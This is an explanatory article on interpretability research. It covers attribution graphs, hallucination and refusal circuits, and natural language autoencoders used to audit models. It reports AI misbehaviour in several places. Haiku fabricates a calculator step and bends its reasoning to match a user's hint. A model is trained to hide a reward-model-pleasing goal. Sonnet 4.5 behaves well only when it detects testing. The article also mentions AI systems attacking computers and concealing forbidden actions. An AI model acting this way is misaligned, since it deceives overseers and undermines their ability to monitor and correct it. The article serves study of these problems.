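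In the largest model's graph, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an". Switching off such planning features made models worse at choosing "an", and boosting them to five times their usual activity greatly improved performance on cases the models had got wrong. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests they have an early form of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded.

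The results for rhyme were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme, but it seems to write most of the second line without much planning. Near the end, it attends back to the first line and retrieves the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the altered second lines didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did, so they found little backward planning. In a small minority of couplets, larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, and these could help produce short phrases such as "in the night".

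Both studies find forward planning. They may disagree about backward planning because they tested it differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and looked for any result above chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, which still pointed to the original rhyme. A weak tendency to prepare for a rhyme could therefore show up in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's.

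### Open tools and replications

Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer, an open-source library built by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic released it with an interface on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features inside models. Users can enter a prompt, generate an attribution graph, label its parts, and test their interpretation by changing features and seeing how the output changes. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that also trace attention.

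The "Circuits Research Landscape" report (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, brought together results from several groups that had tried the method. They report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and has a shortcut alongside this path. The collaborators also published a graph of the French opposites prompt in that model.

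Other results were harder to interpret. Goodfire studied how GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features promoted larger numbers, as expected. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The overall results also differed from those of an earlier study of the same behaviour, especially because some features responded only to a narrow range of years.

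The addition results conflicted more sharply with the work of other researchers, who had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The attribution graphs show lookup-table features instead. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix, because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. Comparing many related prompts could reveal the shape, but a single graph covers only one sum.

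### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a case where they could recover the shape behind a set of features. They studied how Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed width. This is harder for a model than for a person, because tokens don't come with character counts. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more, including the space and full stop, so Haiku starts a new line.

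The graph shows Haiku comparing its position in the line with the width of the previous line to estimate how much space is left. Haiku then combines this estimate with features for the next word. Ten features represent the position, and their ranges overlap, so usually two are active at once. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65.

This overlap made the team suspect that the features were pieces of something continuous. They averaged Haiku's activity at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, meaning that a single number, here the character count, locates any point on it. It keeps nearby counts distinguishable while using only a few dimensions. A straight line would have to pack the counts very close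 together or spread them over an enormous range, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

It also makes the next step much easier to describe. Line widths lie on a curve of their own, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A head's score is then high when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The same process described in terms of features is a long list of interactions between particular positions and particular widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

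They tested the curve by replacing its six dimensions in Haiku's activity with the average values for a different count, which changed where Haiku broke the line. They also disrupted the line-break prediction by adding "@@", a marker in records of code changes, to the aluminum prompt. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", so adding it diverted their attention. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

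The team still needed features to find the curve, because when they first tried to do without them, they didn't know which quantities to look for. It is also unclear how common such curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested four other tasks in Gemma-2 and Qwen3 models, including bracket depth and indentation. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, but not when it had to combine information across positions. Haiku's line count does require combining information this way, so the rule may not hold for every model or task.

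### Components that recur

Lindsey and colleagues found several components in many of their graphs. Most paths begin with features for particular tokens, pass through more abstract features, and end with features that promote particular output words. Several paths often lead to the same answer, as with Dallas and Austin. The model often stores information for later at line breaks and punctuation, including the planned rhyme in the rabbit couplet. In the early layers, attention tends to collect information from earlier tokens, and much of the remaining computation then happens at the final position. Some circuits, such as the one for declining to answer, are active by default until other features suppress them. Late layers often contain features that become active just before a likely word and make that word less likely. These features may regulate the model's confidence, but the team doesn't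 know why they are so common. Much of a typical graph is also routine. In an addition problem, many features represent only the presence of numbers or promote numbers in general, without helping determine which number is correct.

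## What the graphs showed about unreliable behaviour, and their use for safety

Several of the companion paper's cases concern invented facts, misleading explanations, a hidden goal and refusals, all of which affect whether people can rely on a model. These cases are also the most relevant to safety, and researchers disagree about how much this kind of work can contribute to it.

### Invented facts

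Language models sometimes hallucinate, presenting false information as fact. Training on ordinary text encourages this because it teaches a model to guess a plausible continuation. Lindsey and colleagues made up the name Michael Batkin and gave Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked Haiku the question as a user would, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Fine-tuning had taught the model not to guess as an assistant, and the team looked for the circuit responsible.

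In the graph for the apology, sports features push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are on in any user-assistant conversation activate this group directly, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect, and also seem to be on unless something suppresses them.

When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". To test this, the team boosted the "known" features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies like "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had interesting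 effects only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

That part is enough to explain one real hallucination. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the companion paper, it said it had no reliable information. Several of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy and none were for Batson. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined the Karpathy question too. Apparently, recognising his name had turned off the default refusal, and Haiku then guessed a plausible paper.

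In O'Reilly's podcast interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen compared this case to knowing that you know an actor's name but being unable to recall it. A person would normally admit this, while a model may keep talking. He also said that these features aren't a hallucination detector. They can show that the model treats a person as familiar, but not which of its statements about that person are false. He described telling real facts from invented ones inside a model as an open research question.

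### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it may not be enough to check a model, because a model's explanation can differ from its computation, as it did when Haiku gave a schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59. The team compared three maths problems to see whether they could use graphs to detect the difference.

One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows Haiku working it out from the square root of 64. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. The team thinks Haiku guessed, but couldn't rule out a computation that the graph didn't capture.

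The last problem used the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, Haiku had to multiply it by 5. According to the graph, Haiku divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine, so that its written steps would lead to the user's answer.

Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the team also varied the answer that the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem ended at whatever number the user gave. On the square-root problem, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This second test is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on the cross-layer transcoder. Someone who suspected Haiku of working backwards could therefore have caught it just by editing the prompt.

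The researchers chose these problems with a clear guess about what they would find, and they acknowledge that a real audit would be harder. The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, since that depends on attention. In the O'Reilly interview, Ameisen concluded only that people can't always trust the reasoning a model writes down. He added that his team hadn't studied in depth how reasoning models, which write at length before answering, differ from others.

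Some of a model's reasoning may not appear in its output. The team described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. In the graph, the patient's details, chiefly her pregnancy and blood pressure, activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt doesn't mention. These features then promote other symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

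Ameisen found it striking that Haiku could do all this before writing a word. Lindsey and colleagues warn that one brief case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. In another case, about a man with signs of heart failure, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. This is a good question for distinguishing between two likely diagnoses, but the team couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared them.

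### A model with a hidden goal

The team also studied a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training text included descriptions of a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during training. According to the study, reward models have odd biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases. It then began to exploit others without being trained to, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it kept this aim secret when asked.

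Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the biases in the fictional study. They gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as a conversation with a user, and the feature was active on every one. Without that format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem, which is relevant to one of the biases. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the feature to be active only when a bias was relevant. The model seemed to have made the biases part of its character as an assistant.

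They then traced particular responses. When asked for a poem, the model usually added a rhyme about the poem, a bias it had not been trained to exploit. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of this rhyme from about 48% to 12%. After a list of top law schools, the model abruptly told the user in 42% of samples to call 911 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote. Suppressing the bias features cut these rates to 6% and zero.

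The chocolate behaviour was different, because the model had been trained directly to recommend chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, it answered "Chocolate", and the bias features played only a small part. Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients promoted "chocolate" directly. Training seems to have taught the model this specific response as well as the general aim. Someone who saw only the responses could easily have attributed all three behaviours to the same cause.

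The researchers knew the goal before they began, and they trained the transcoder on text that included the descriptions of the fictional study. So the case is good evidence that graphs can trace how a known goal influences a response, but weak evidence that an auditor who didn't know the goal would find it.

### Refusals

Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not one for cleaning with both, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. To find out how the model recognises harmful requests in general, the team looked at the transcoder's weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

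Ameisen and his colleagues found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, that are mostly active in ordinary text. These feed into broader features that are typically active when a user makes any harmful request. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text, without conversations, had very few refusal features. This suggests that a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm, and fine-tuning then connects them to a general category of harmful requests. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals. These features fell into loose groups, so refusing probably involves more than a single yes-or-no test.

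A request meant to get around Haiku's safeguards didn't trigger a refusal at first. Once Haiku had begun to answer, its tendency to produce grammatical sentences delayed the refusal further.

### Ameisen on debugging a model

Ameisen said on the O'Reilly podcast that researchers study a model more as they would a mouse than a program. But he hopes interpretability will provide something like a debugger, which shows programmers the value of every variable while a program runs. For a model, it would show which features are active and how they affect one another, and the developer could ask whether they should. He expects the people who build models to use it first, and compared a model's users to a website's users, who can't debug its servers. At the time of the interview, the interpretability team was still doing most of this work at Anthropic, and he didn't want to sound too optimistic.

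The comparison doesn't extend to repairs. A programmer who finds a badly set variable can correct it, but someone who finds a faulty mechanism in a model usually has to work out which examples would teach it to behave differently, then train it again. Ameisen likened this to doing neuroscience on a developing child when the only available treatment is a change to the school curriculum. After a diagnosis, one might prescribe more maths lessons, with no guarantee that they will work.

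He still thinks the effort is worthwhile. If he gave software developers a short talk, he would use the first slide to tell them that language models are complicated and interesting, and that people can understand them.

### How much the graphs can promise

Some early readers got a slightly stronger impression of the method than its creators intended. On the day the papers came out, the developer Simon Willison, in his link-blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), quoted a description of graphs that can "trace the chain of intermediate steps" from prompt to response, but the wording in the companion paper's introduction is "partially trace". The researchers roughly estimate that the method succeeds on about a quarter of prompts, and they add that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

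Lindsey and colleagues caution that an auditor using these graphs might get lucky and catch a problem, but would very likely miss the computation that mattered, so a search that found nothing would be only slight evidence that a model was safe. They also doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term tool, and describe the method as a stepping stone.

They argue for continuing the work because researchers often don't know what to look for. Simpler tools can test a guess about how a model works, but making the right guess may be the harder part, and more so as models become more capable. When a graph works, a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, although checking it takes longer.

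### Full understanding or nearer-term uses

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious hope of reading a neural network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context rather than for a single prompt. This would address the weakness in the safety audits, because if researchers could account for nearly everything a model does, finding no dangerous mechanism would be real evidence that there wasn't one.

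Turner and colleagues also explain why this is hard. Even with a perfect set of features, a model has to pass them all through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. This may explain the large weights between unrelated features that Ameisen and colleagues found in their transcoders. These "interference weights" don't help the model and may even harm its performance. Turner and colleagues studied them in a single-layer transformer, which suggests that a complete account of a commercial model is still far off.

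Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) why it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. It was disappointed with the progress so far, including its own. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools still left significant errors, with no sign that these would disappear. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments.

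The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shaped its view. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately at a given level of sparsity. It later decided that this accuracy was a poor measure of how useful the tools were. It learned more from trying them on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

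Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and adding complexity only if that fails. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it was often behaving well because it recognised that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The best version of the direction came from comparing only two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used the example to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

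Google DeepMind and Lindsey and colleagues disagree less than the word "pivot" suggests. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want it to stop. It also agrees that sparse autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, including planning and hidden goals, which is the main advantage that Lindsey and colleagues claim for their graphs. They still disagree about how to judge long-term work. Google DeepMind wants to judge it by results on practical tasks, while Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

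### Translating activity into text

Natural language autoencoders, one of Anthropic's newer methods, are easier to apply to practical tasks. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), acknowledges that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because people still have to interpret their complex output. A natural language autoencoder produces ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Ameisen, describe how it works in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

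The method uses two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives the vector h from one token position at one layer and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average error

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

In principle, the reconstructor can succeed only if the description contains the right information. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

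They measure success as

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The error formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The initial training and a penalty for drifting too far from it keep the text readable, but the descriptions still contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

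Researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version had sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, once in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The audit overcame the difficulty Ameisen had described because it traced the behaviour to examples that developers could correct.

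Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden goal. They asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with it, and agents with the new method did better than those without it. Some succeeded without access to the training data behind the goal, which makes this a more realistic test than the earlier study with graphs. But a description covers only one layer and one token position. It can suggest what the model is representing there but, unlike an attribution graph, doesn't try to trace the steps that produced that representation.

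Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities by the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that over the past year it has moved towards work it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

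Monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly are more urgently needed because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason to inspect internal activity is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.
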